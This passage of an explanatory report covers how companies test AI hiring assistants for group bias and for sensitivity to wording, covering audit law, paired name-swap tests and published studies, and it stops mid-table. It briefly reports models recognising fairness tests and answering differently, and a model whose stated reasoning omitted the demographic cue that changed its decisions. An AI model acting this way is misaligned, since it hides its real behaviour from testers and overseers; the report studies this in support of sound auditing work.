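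The rule is unreliable in small samples. Suppose the assistant recommends 10 of 20 women and 7 of 20 men. The ratio is 0.7, which fails, but recommending one more man would raise it to the 0.8 threshold. If the 17 recommendations were assigned at random among the 40 applicants, the two groups would still differ by three or more recommendations about 52% of the time. The same 1978 guidelines allow for differences based on small numbers.

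In a large sample, the ratio can pass the four-fifths rule despite a gap that chance would almost never produce. With 2,000 applicants in each group, for example, selection rates of 50% and 41% give a passing ratio of 0.82, but 180 fewer people in the second group get an interview. The company should therefore report the counts and a confidence interval, the range of gaps consistent with the data, alongside the ratio.

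### Groups within groups

Comparing men with women, and then one ethnic group with another, can hide discrimination against people who belong to a particular combination. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of four groups:

| | Ethnic group A | Ethnic group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recommended | 60 | 40 | 100 of 200 |
| Men recommended | 40 | 60 | 100 of 200 |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

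Every total is 50%, so testing sex and ethnicity separately gives perfect ratios of 1, even though women from group B do only two-thirds as well as women from group A.

Finding such patterns takes many applicants, because each extra attribute divides the sample again. Error rates suffer most, since the TPR uses only the qualified people in a group. The company's own sample shows how quickly the numbers fall, assuming that a quarter of every subgroup is qualified:

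| Group | Applicants | Qualified | Effect of one decision on the TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 50 | 2 percentage points |
| Men from an ethnic group that makes up 10% of applicants | 20 | 5 | 20 points |
| Those among them who are over 50 (a quarter) | 5 | about 1 | about 100 points |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop in TPR from 0.8 to 0.7 at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need roughly 290 qualified people in each group. At a base rate of 25%, that means nearly 1,200 applicants per group, which is more than a company hiring one accounts manager will get.

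The four-fifths rule compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Very small groups often have extreme rates by chance, so one of them can set the standard for the rest. If the assistant recommends three of the four applicants in one group, and that 75% rate is the highest, every group with a rate below 60% fails.

Combining several hiring rounds gives testers more cases, provided that the assistant has not changed in between. Testers can also create as many synthetic applicants as they want. Asenion, an assurance company, did this to test Mind Interview, a Taiwanese tool that scores answers to interview questions. According to IMDA, Asenion assigned the same fixed answers to synthetic candidates of different sexes and races, including combinations of the two, and applied the four-fifths rule to the scores. This method measures whether the score changes when only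 the person described changes, not how the tool treats real applicants, whose answers and careers differ.

### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. For tools that score candidates, the rate is the share of each group scoring above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the "impact ratio".

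The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Because the audit uses no reference labels, it is cheap but does not measure error rates. Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some of the freak results described above but gives the smallest groups the least protection.

In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had checked the websites of 391 employers for evidence of compliance and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports don't prove that employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that largely determine the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The hiring company, whose recruiter reads every recommendation, could argue that its assistant is exempt. The city has done little to test such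 arguments. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have imposed duties to manage risk and assess impact. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, and its duties start on 1 January 2027. Companies must tell people when they use automated decision-making technology in decisions about employment and other important matters. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, they must explain what part the technology played. People can then have factual errors corrected and ask for human review. The Assembly's summary mentions no bias audit,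 and Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* describes the change as a shift towards transparency and consumer rights.

Colorado's law reaches further than New York's in one respect. It covers tools that only guide or assist a decision, as long as their output has more than a trivial influence and affects the outcome (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The hiring assistant would probably qualify. The detailed rules were still in draft in late October, when the state held a hearing on them. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

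California's rules start on the same day but cover only tools that substantially replace human decisions. They generally require a business to offer either an alternative process or a human appeal. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a tool used solely to assess ability for a hiring decision is exempt from this requirement if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A business that relies on the exception has good reason to run a parity test, since it may have to defend its claim that the tool meets these conditions.

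*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the EU's high-risk rules to December 2027, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Under the amended data requirements on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and test sets must represent the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must also address their assumptions about what the data measure, which would include the assumption that a recruiter's label identifies a qualified applicant. The article does not prescribe a parity metric or a threshold, so developers still have to choose between the conflicting measures.

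A parity test also requires data on who belongs to which group, but European data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity, health and religion. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The European Union has now extended that permission to organisations that use these systems, where the processing is strictly necessary.

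## Comparing outputs when only the person described changes

A counterfactual test compares the outputs for two versions of the same application that differ only in what they reveal about the applicant's group. Because both versions have the same qualifications, different base rates between groups cannot explain a gap in the outputs. Unlike a parity test, a counterfactual test doesn't require records of who belongs to which group. It also doesn't require the reference labels that most parity measures need.

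### Building and running the pairs

IMDA calls this method perturbation testing. Testers can change the attribute directly, for example from "male" to "female", or change a proxy, a detail that a model could use to guess the attribute. In Singapore, having completed National Service suggests that someone is a male citizen. A name can suggest sex, ethnicity or religion, and a career break to care for children suggests that someone is a mother. The hiring company's input filter deletes dates of birth, but a graduation year still reveals roughly how old someone is.

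The company can run the test in six steps:

1. Choose the base applications, including plenty of borderline ones, because a small bias seldom changes the result for an outstanding or hopeless candidate.
2. Change one detail everywhere it appears. A new first name also has to replace the old one in the email address and the reference letters.
3. Compare the two texts with a program to confirm that nothing else differs.
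4. Run both versions several times with the same model version and settings.
5. Run one version against itself, to see how often the recommendation changes by chance.
6. Count the changed recommendations, or flips, in each direction, and measure any shift in scores.

Changing only one thing about a person is often hard. If testers delete a two-year career break, the applicant gains two years of experience. They can keep the experience equal by starting her career two years later, but then she looks younger. Names can also suggest several traits at once. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked what their test names suggested and found that perceived social class varied with perceived race. A difference in outputs between two names may therefore be partly due to perceived class.

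### Counting flips and their direction

Suppose the assistant recommends one borderline applicant in nine of ten runs under a man's name and in six of ten under a woman's. The shift is 0.3. If those shares are the true probabilities, a single run of each version would show a flip against the woman 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4), a flip against the man 6% of the time, and no flip 58% of the time. One run per version is therefore unreliable for judging an individual case, although chance matters less over many applications.

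The company now sends 200 applications through the assistant once under each name, and does the same with a rival product. It also uses the earlier test in which it submitted 200 unchanged applications twice and 8 recommendations differed:

| | Only the man's version gets an interview | Only the woman's version gets an interview | Total flips | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring assistant | 16 | 4 | 20 | 6 percentage points |
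| Rival product | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Identical versions, hiring assistant | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Both products have a flip rate of 10%, but only the hiring assistant puts women at a disadvantage overall. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether such an imbalance could be due to chance. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, it calculates

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

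For the hiring assistant, this is 11² / 20, or about 6. Values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time when both directions are equally likely, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The rival's result is harder to interpret. Its gap is zero, but 20 flips would still be a lot if its identical versions also differed only 8 times. The name would then be helping some women and harming others, perhaps depending on the job history beside it. To conclude this, the company needs the rival's own baseline, because some products vary more between runs than others.

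*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared names that suggest Black and white applicants in 24,024 pairs per model. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers in 5.8% of pairs. Of these, 953 favoured the white name and 443 the Black name, a net gap of 2.1 points in favour of white names. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in about 15% of pairs, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a net gap of 3.0 points in favour of Black names. The study set the temperature to zero to make each decision repeatable, but answers can still vary at that setting, so an unknown share of the differences may be due to chance.

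When more than two groups are compared, the spread across them should be set against the spread across the same number of identical runs. Suppose that two identical runs of an application differ by 2 points on average on a 100-point scale. The gap between the highest and lowest of six identical runs will then average about 4.5 points, because six draws spread further than two. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two runs and mistook a ratio of about 2.4 for substantial bias, although the expected ratio without bias is 2.25.

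### A test of a product on sale

AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) gives more detail on the Mind Interview test from the last section, in which synthetic candidates gave identical answers. The tool covers an employer's three main interview questions, and only hiring managers see the scores. The testers from Asenion, then called Fairly AI, struggled to create realistic profiles without introducing other differences, so they generated the profiles with a controlled random procedure. They also scored the answers several times and used statistics to calculate the minimum number of runs.

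The testers also wrote deliberately good and bad answers, and checked that the good ones scored above the average and the bad ones below it. This check matters because a tool that gave every candidate the same score would pass the bias test.

The four-fifths rule was a lenient threshold for this design. It leaves room for real differences between groups of applicants, but these candidates gave identical answers, so no legitimate difference could explain even a ratio of 0.9. A better threshold would be the amount that results vary when the same input is repeated. The case study is a useful model for designing a test, but it publishes no scores or ratios, so it is not evidence that the tool is fair.

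### What audits of models in hiring have found

Economists developed the paired method to test employers by sending them matched fictitious applications. In a recent American experiment with about 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by about two percentage points. Researchers have since given the same task to language models, and most of the newer models they tested did not repeat the employers' pattern.

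Gao and colleagues gave 14 models about 6,000 real American job advertisements and asked them to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white names, and it favoured men by 1.9 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested on gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations, but they tested only one model from 2023, so their evidence for a trend is much weaker than their evidence for the direction of bias in later models.

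Morla and colleagues found differences in the same direction with four models. In every hiring comparison where the groups differed detectably, names suggesting white men scored lowest. The effect was small, at most about a third of the normal variation between runs.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions than for the female versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

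Besides the name, title and pronouns, those versions differed in wording. The men's résumés used words such as "technical lead", while the women's used words such as "people manager". Keita and colleagues therefore varied the two changes separately on 300 résumés, so that some had a woman's name with the men's wording and others had a man's name with the women's wording. The men's wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of four models in the recruiter role and for one of four in the HR role. Where that effect was detectable, it explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. A company that hid only applicants' names would leave the rest of the gap in place. But some of the wording may be relevant to pay, since a technical lead and a people manager can have different jobs.

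The newest models in these audits show little difference between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned group comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting rates was 0.2 percentage points, and its confidence interval included zero.

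The researchers also added bias to some of the results to test whether their method would detect it. The method measured an added gap of 0.50 ranking places almost exactly, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. The study is therefore good evidence against large effects of names in these short prompts, but weaker evidence against small ones.

Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of otherwise identical applications could not have revealed a bias, because the models declared a tie every time, whether the applications differed in the applicant's race or only in a hobby. When asked what the request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which the models seldom recognised as a test. In those rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of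 a place, at least as much as any group gained or lost.

A published ranking of bias is a poor basis for a company's choice of model. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten tests on ten leading models. The tests detected bias but ranked the models differently. Rankings by age bias at first matched slightly better than chance, but even that result did not hold up in a further check.

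### When realistic details bring bias back

Critics object that short, artificial tests do not predict bias in realistic tasks. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports experiments that support this objection. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a short prompt and a résumé, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page.

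Adding the details for Meta raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2% to 11% in favour of Black candidates. Gaps of 6% to 9% appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaged over four wordings of the instruction not to discriminate, the largest gap was 12%, but some combinations of model, context and wording reached 15%. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing the diversity language from Meta's text made little difference.

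Other changes had effects that were hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, the gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers used an older Claude model for this part because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

Proxies for race produced bias even when résumés had no names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés, using either historically Black institutions (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white ones (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions. College affiliation may also signal prestige or region, so race is not the only possible explanation.

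In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic cue changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Reading the explanations would not have revealed the cue's effect, so testers have to compare the decisions.

Finding no difference with a short prompt is weak evidence about a full application, so the objection is sound. It also applies to Vohra and Ravikiran's results, since they used minimal prompts and in most cases turned off the models' reasoning. But the realistic prompts were still simplified, generally without a detailed job description, and the models are now old. The hiring company should run its pairs through the complete assistant, with its own system prompt, job description and hiring guidelines, and repeat the test when any of these changes.

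### Generating cases automatically

Writing pairs by hand covers few combinations of attributes. *GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) generates the pairs with three techniques from conventional testing, starting from 15 sentence templates. One template describes a middle-aged Hispanic woman who is a senior engineer, has money problems and wants career advice.

- Equivalence classes divide each attribute into groups of values, and the program tries a value from each. "Hispanic" becomes "Asian".
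- Mutation strengthens, negates or replaces a detail. "Financial hardship" becomes "severe financial hardship".
- Boundary values push an attribute to its extremes. "Middle-aged" becomes "young", and "senior" becomes "beginner".

The program then changes or removes a sensitive attribute in each sentence and checks whether the response keeps the same tone. Srinivasan and Abdel generated 37,000 sentences and used 7,000 of them. They report a fault detection rate of 0.73 on GPT-4 and 0.69 on Llama 3, compared with 0.54 and 0.51 for simple templates.

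These rates probably overstate the unfairness. In the researchers' example, the final pair changes the person from a woman to a man but also from a beginner to a senior engineer, and a beginner and a senior engineer should get different advice. The researchers also collected only one response per sentence, so they had no baseline for how much responses to the same sentence vary.

The techniques are still useful if the company keeps the job-related details fixed. It could divide career breaks into four classes (none, under a year, one to five years, longer) and combine them with two sexes and three age bands. That gives 24 versions of each application. With 50 applications and five runs of each version, the test needs 6,000 requests. To test boundary values, the company could compare breaks of 11 and 13 months, in case the model treats a full year as a threshold.

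Random changes waste many of these requests, because some details interact with a protected attribute far more than others. In *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, Du and Chen (2025) found that age interacted strongly with marital status in one income dataset, but hardly at all with education. Their program, CausalFT, uses the training data to estimate which other feature the protected attribute affects most. It then treats the pair as the possible source of discrimination and searches for unfair decisions by varying the other features. CausalFT improved existing test generators in 93% of 1,296 trials.

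CausalFT works on models that take tables of data as input, and the gain may not be the same for a language model that processes letters. It also counts a pair as discriminatory when both features differ, which is a looser standard than changing age alone. The hiring company could use the idea by checking which details in past applications correlate with sex, such as career breaks or part-time work, and testing those first.

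### Text and images without a decision

The hiring assistant also writes a summary, which can change even when the recommendation doesn't. In IMDA's example, the application still recommends the candidate, but its reason is now that men or women are "naturally suited" to the role. Testers then need to compare the tone of the text, the quality of the help or the stereotypes it contains, usually with a person or a language model as judge.

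GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, compared descriptions of personality in Appraiser, a product that helps teachers write testimonials for students. According to GovTech's *Fairness Testing in GenAI*, the testers built their data from the product's template and varied the fields that teachers fill in. They noticed that the adjectives in these descriptions fell into stereotypical personality traits, so they counted the adjectives and synonyms for each trait.

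Academic achievements and activities also affect a testimonial, so GovTech used regression to separate their influence from that of the protected attribute. In its simplest form, the calculation is

y = a + b × g + c × z

Here y is the number of adjectives for a trait such as leadership, g is 1 for a girl and 0 for a boy, and z measures achievements. The company would look at b, the average difference in y between girls and boys with the same achievements. If testers use every set of achievements for both a girl and a boy, comparing the average y for girls and boys gives the same answer. GovTech's guide includes no numerical results.

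Averages can miss differences at the extremes. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the hiring assistant's case. It analysed nearly a million résumé summaries from four models. When the name changed, the facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly, mostly among the most extreme summaries and especially with open-source models. When a language model then made hiring decisions from the summaries, its decisions were unstable in both directions, like the rival product's 10 flips each way. The company should therefore compare how often each group gets the most and least enthusiastic summaries, as well as the average tone.

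Quality of help matters most when the protected attribute belongs to the user. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied how a user's name affects a chatbot's answers, because some chatbots store their users' names. They pointed out that people may use chatbots more often to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. They looked for less accurate answers, harmful stereotypes and other differences. Testers cannot simply replay a whole conversation under another name, because the user might have responded differently to a different first answer.

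Later work showed that testing names alone is too narrow. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared four types of cue and found that cues for the same group affected the answers differently. According to a summary of this research in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), even the direction of the measured bias can depend on the cue. A company that finds names have no effect should also try other cues, such as memberships or languages.

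A single story about a woman in an office job is harmless. Stereotyped associations appear only across many outputs, such as when a model gives most women office jobs. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models for short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as a job interview. Three language models then recorded the other attributes each story gave the character. Combining 79 attribute values with 36 situations produced 2,844 stories per model in each language, or about 650,000 in total.

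The researchers measured each association by its lift:

lift(a, b) = P(b given a) / P(b)

If 12% of all characters have an administrative job but 30% of the women do, the association between women and administrative jobs has a lift of 2.5. The study kept associations with a lift of at least 2 that chance was unlikely to explain, and 247 people in the UK rated how harmful they were. All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. All of them linked non-binary characters with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance.

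Larger and more capable models did no better. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of bias, but its stories still contained harmful associations. About half of the harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the languages a model wrote in, so testing only in English would have missed many of them. Raters from other countries might also have recognised harms that the British panel did not.

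The models' harm ratings agreed moderately with people's, but were lower for stereotypes about age, education and income and higher for those about gender. A hiring company that uses a model as a judge should therefore check its ratings of age stereotypes separately.

Testers can count associations in images in the same way. They might request several hundred pictures of "an accounts manager" and have reviewers record the apparent sex, age and ethnicity of each person shown. If the product analyses video interviews, they can use an image generator to alter a candidate's appearance and leave the words unchanged. They then have to check that viewers see the candidate as a member of the intended group and that the alteration has not changed the candidate's expression or the picture quality.

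### Differences that may be correct

Another objection is that some differences between groups are accurate and should stay. *StereoTales* found about 200 benign associations per model, far more than the harmful ones, including a link between old age and retirement. A health chatbot should mention pregnancy to some patients and not others. An application that gave everyone the same answer would be less useful and sometimes dangerous.

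This is a good reason not to treat every difference as a fault. Le Jeune and colleagues avoided doing so by having their raters judge harm. But an association can be accurate for a group and still be unfair to a person. Many people aged 64 are close to retirement, but a summary that calls a 64-year-old applicant "probably near retirement" replaces information about her with a guess. An applicant's name is not relevant to the job, and the company has to decide which other details are relevant when hiring.

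Proxies are more difficult because they can also carry relevant information. A long career break may mean that an accountant has missed changes in tax rules. If the company decides that this matters, it can still test whether the assistant applies the standard equally, by giving the same applications to men and women with and without a break. Suppose it gets these interview rates:

| | No break | Five-year break | Cost of the break |
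|---|---|---|---|
| Man's name | 50% | 44% | 6 points |
| Woman's name | 50% | 36% | 14 points |

The company might defend the six points that a man loses for a break, but not the further eight that a woman loses, because she has the same experience and was away for the same time. Testing names only on applications without a break would have shown no difference.

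## How wording and format change the answers

The simplest form of sensitivity analysis changes only how a job application presents the person and the facts, whereas a counterfactual test changes the person. Engineers call this change in presentation a prompt perturbation. If the hiring assistant recommends an interview for someone who "was responsible for payroll" but rejects the same person when she "ran payroll", its answer depends on wording that should not matter.

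### Keeping the meaning fixed

The hiring company can vary five things:

- wording, as in the payroll example
- spelling, such as "acountant" for "accountant"
- layout, such as bullet points turned into a paragraph
- the order of information, such as skills before education
- language, such as the same application in English and in Malay

Each version must mean the same as the original, and automatic rewriting often fails at this. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) used a program to swap medical terms for synonyms, and it replaced "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope". Text similarity scores offer little protection. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can get a high similarity score.

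A stricter check is whether each text implies the other. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues had a language model write ten versions of each of 200 medical exam questions. They kept a version only if at least two of three specialised programs classified it and the original as implying each other. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed the versions that passed, after which 1,761 of the 2,000 remained. The hiring company needs far fewer versions, so a recruiter could read them all.

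### Three ways to measure the change

Suppose the company prepares four versions of five applications and compares the assistant's recommendations with the recruiters' decisions:

| Application | Recruiters | Original | Typing errors | Skills first | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interview | Interview | Interview | Interview | Interview |
| 2 | Interview | Interview | Reject | Interview | Reject |
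| 3 | Interview | Reject | Interview | Reject | Interview |
| 4 | Interview | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Interview | Reject |
| Accuracy | | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The *range of accuracy* is the gap between the best and worst versions, here 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points.

*Answer consistency* is the share of applications that get the same answer in every version. Only applications 1 and 4 do, so consistency is 2/5, or 40%.

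Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues published a third measure, *meaning-preserving variation sensitivity* (MVS). For an input x and a set T of changes that keep its meaning,

MVS(x) = (number of changes t in T for which f(t(x)) differs from f(x)) / (number of changes in T)

Application 2 gets a different answer for two of its three changed versions, so its MVS is 0.67. The average over the five applications is 0.33, and a perfectly stable assistant would score 0.

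The range can hide most of the instability. The original and the version with typing errors produce different answers for applications 2 and 3, but their accuracy is the same because one answer changed from right to wrong and the other from wrong to right.

Consistency tends to fall as the company tries more versions of a prompt, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with more attempts. A report should therefore state how many versions the company tried. As in a counterfactual test, the company also needs a baseline from running the unchanged prompt the same number of times.

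### A dispute about scoring

Before 2025, researchers found that format alone could have large effects. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that trivial changes in prompt formatting could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In another case, relabelling the options in a science test from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four open models.

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this variation came from the scoring. Many earlier experiments used rigid programs that search for an answer in one fixed form or compare the probabilities of fixed answer labels. A program that searches for "B" will mark a correct answer wrong if the model writes "the second option". A new template, the standard text around a question that tells the model how to respond, can make these scoring errors more common even if the model's answers are just as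 good.

Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers with rigid programs, where these existed, and with a language model that compared each answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge's, so rule-based scoring can work well if the rules are flexible enough.

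The argument is convincing about average accuracy. But Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and only 73% of these questions got the same mark under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, the share was 52%. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence that templates matter little, yet more than a quarter of the questions were marked right under some templates and wrong under others. The standard deviation of average accuracy does not measure these changes in individual answers.

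A model judge can also be sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a small test in which two judges chose the better of two responses under two equivalent sets of instructions. One judge preferred the same response both times on 8 of 10 questions, and the other did so on 7. Hua and colleagues' judge had an easier task because it was given the correct answer, and a second judge produced nearly the same results. The hiring company's judge has no correct summary for comparison, so the company should reword the judge's instructions too and check whether the scores change.

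Prompt wording can affect average accuracy even when answers are scored carefully. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tried 61 prompts on ten models that read images or video, and accuracy shifted by up to 15%. In more than 99% of the responses they checked by hand, which came from two models, their program had extracted the answer a human reader would infer. However, some of their prompts changed the task. One told the model to act as a careless student, which would be expected to affect its accuracy.

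### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Hua and colleagues varied the template and left the questions alone. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded the questions themselves. They tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions with free-form answers, and accepted equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4. They then compared the result for the original wording with the most common result across all wordings:

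| Model and question set | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common result | Questions whose result changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.2% | 9.7% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% |

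Accuracy barely moved in any row, yet the result changed on up to 23% of the questions. On the factual questions, some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which matters less than losing a right one. Rigid scoring is unlikely to explain the changes. Taking the most common result limits the effect of any one faulty paraphrase. Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent, as were models that reasoned at length before answering.

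The clinical study by Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues found that small models are also sensitive to wording. They tested seven general and nine medical models, all open and with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On average, 7% to 17% of the reworded questions got a different answer from the original. For 15% to 37% of questions, at least one version changed whether the model was right. Replacing clinical terms with everyday language and recasting the question were among the most disruptive changes, while expanding an abbreviation had little effect. Medical training made no consistent difference.

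These researchers counted the most probable option as the model's answer, a rigid scoring method that Hua and colleagues criticise. This matters less here because the options and instructions stayed the same, so the method should have erred about equally on every version. A bigger concern is that the researchers compressed the models to save memory. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B uncompressed, the share of questions affected fell from 20% to 12% on one of the two test sets.

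Alkaeed's other study is much weaker evidence. It used 100 questions and five older models, and the share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to 93–95% when the sentence structure changed. A drop of about five points does not support Alkaeed's conclusion that clinicians cannot reliably trust models that behave like this, especially since the rewriting may have changed the meaning of some questions.

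*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering 50 open models. It breaks down each model's score for the right answer into contributions from combinations of words, such as "green" and "hand", which together suggest a beginner. Users never see these contributions. The researchers switched between five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Even when the final answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important contributions reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

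This does not refute Hua and colleagues, because an internal shift that leaves the answer unchanged harms nobody. Measuring the shift is more useful for comparing models. Larger models shifted less than smaller ones in the same family, and almost all models trained to follow instructions shifted less than their versions without that training. Adding a single worked example to the prompt also reduced the shift. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) offers a partial explanation, based on models of up to 4 billion parameters. In these models, the internal representations of two prompts with the same meaning move further apart as they pass through the layers. Forcing them together at one layer made the output less sensitive to wording.

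### What holds for newer models

Newer commercial models still change some of their answers when a question is paraphrased or contains typing errors. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Typing and spacing errors lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, while paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made its results worse. The models had to reply with an option letter, so rigid scoring may account for part of the loss.

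*Hallucination-R1* (2026) paraphrases factual questions in ways designed to expose errors. Depending on the question set, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to at least one of five paraphrases for 12% to 25% of the questions it had first answered correctly. These rates are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see.

Changes to a question's logical form can be harder still. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 350 families of equivalent questions. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the base questions right but answered consistently across the whole family in only 60.3% of cases. With reasoning turned on, its consistency rose to 85.4%, while the older reasoning model o4-mini reached 96.9%. The hardest change for GPT-5.4-mini was the contrapositive, which turns "every accountant has a degree" into "nobody without a degree is an accountant".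 The two sentences are equivalent, but the second takes more work to understand, so this test measures reasoning as well as sensitivity to wording.

Together, the studies support a narrower claim than the early ones did. Rigid scoring caused most of the large swings in average accuracy for models trained to follow instructions. Individual answers do change, and the best evidence for this comes from open models of up to 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's models up to GPT-4.1. The evidence for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 is more limited but consistent with this. Suppliers have since replaced all of these models, so the hiring company has to measure how much its own assistant's answers change.

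### Testing an assistant with damaged data

FinMate, an assistant made by the anti-fraud software company Tookitaki, helps people who investigate possible money laundering by turning the data behind an alert into a written account of the case. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes how the testing company Resaro checked 400 of these accounts. Resaro used 200 samples in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with deliberate errors. No real client data was available, so the testers made up the cases and knew the correct facts. They measured precision, the share of stated facts that were correct, and recall, the share of the known facts that appeared.

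Some of the 100 damaged samples had realistic mistakes, such as misspelt customer names. Others had values that could not be true. The right response differs between them:

| Error in the data | A sensible response |
|---|---|
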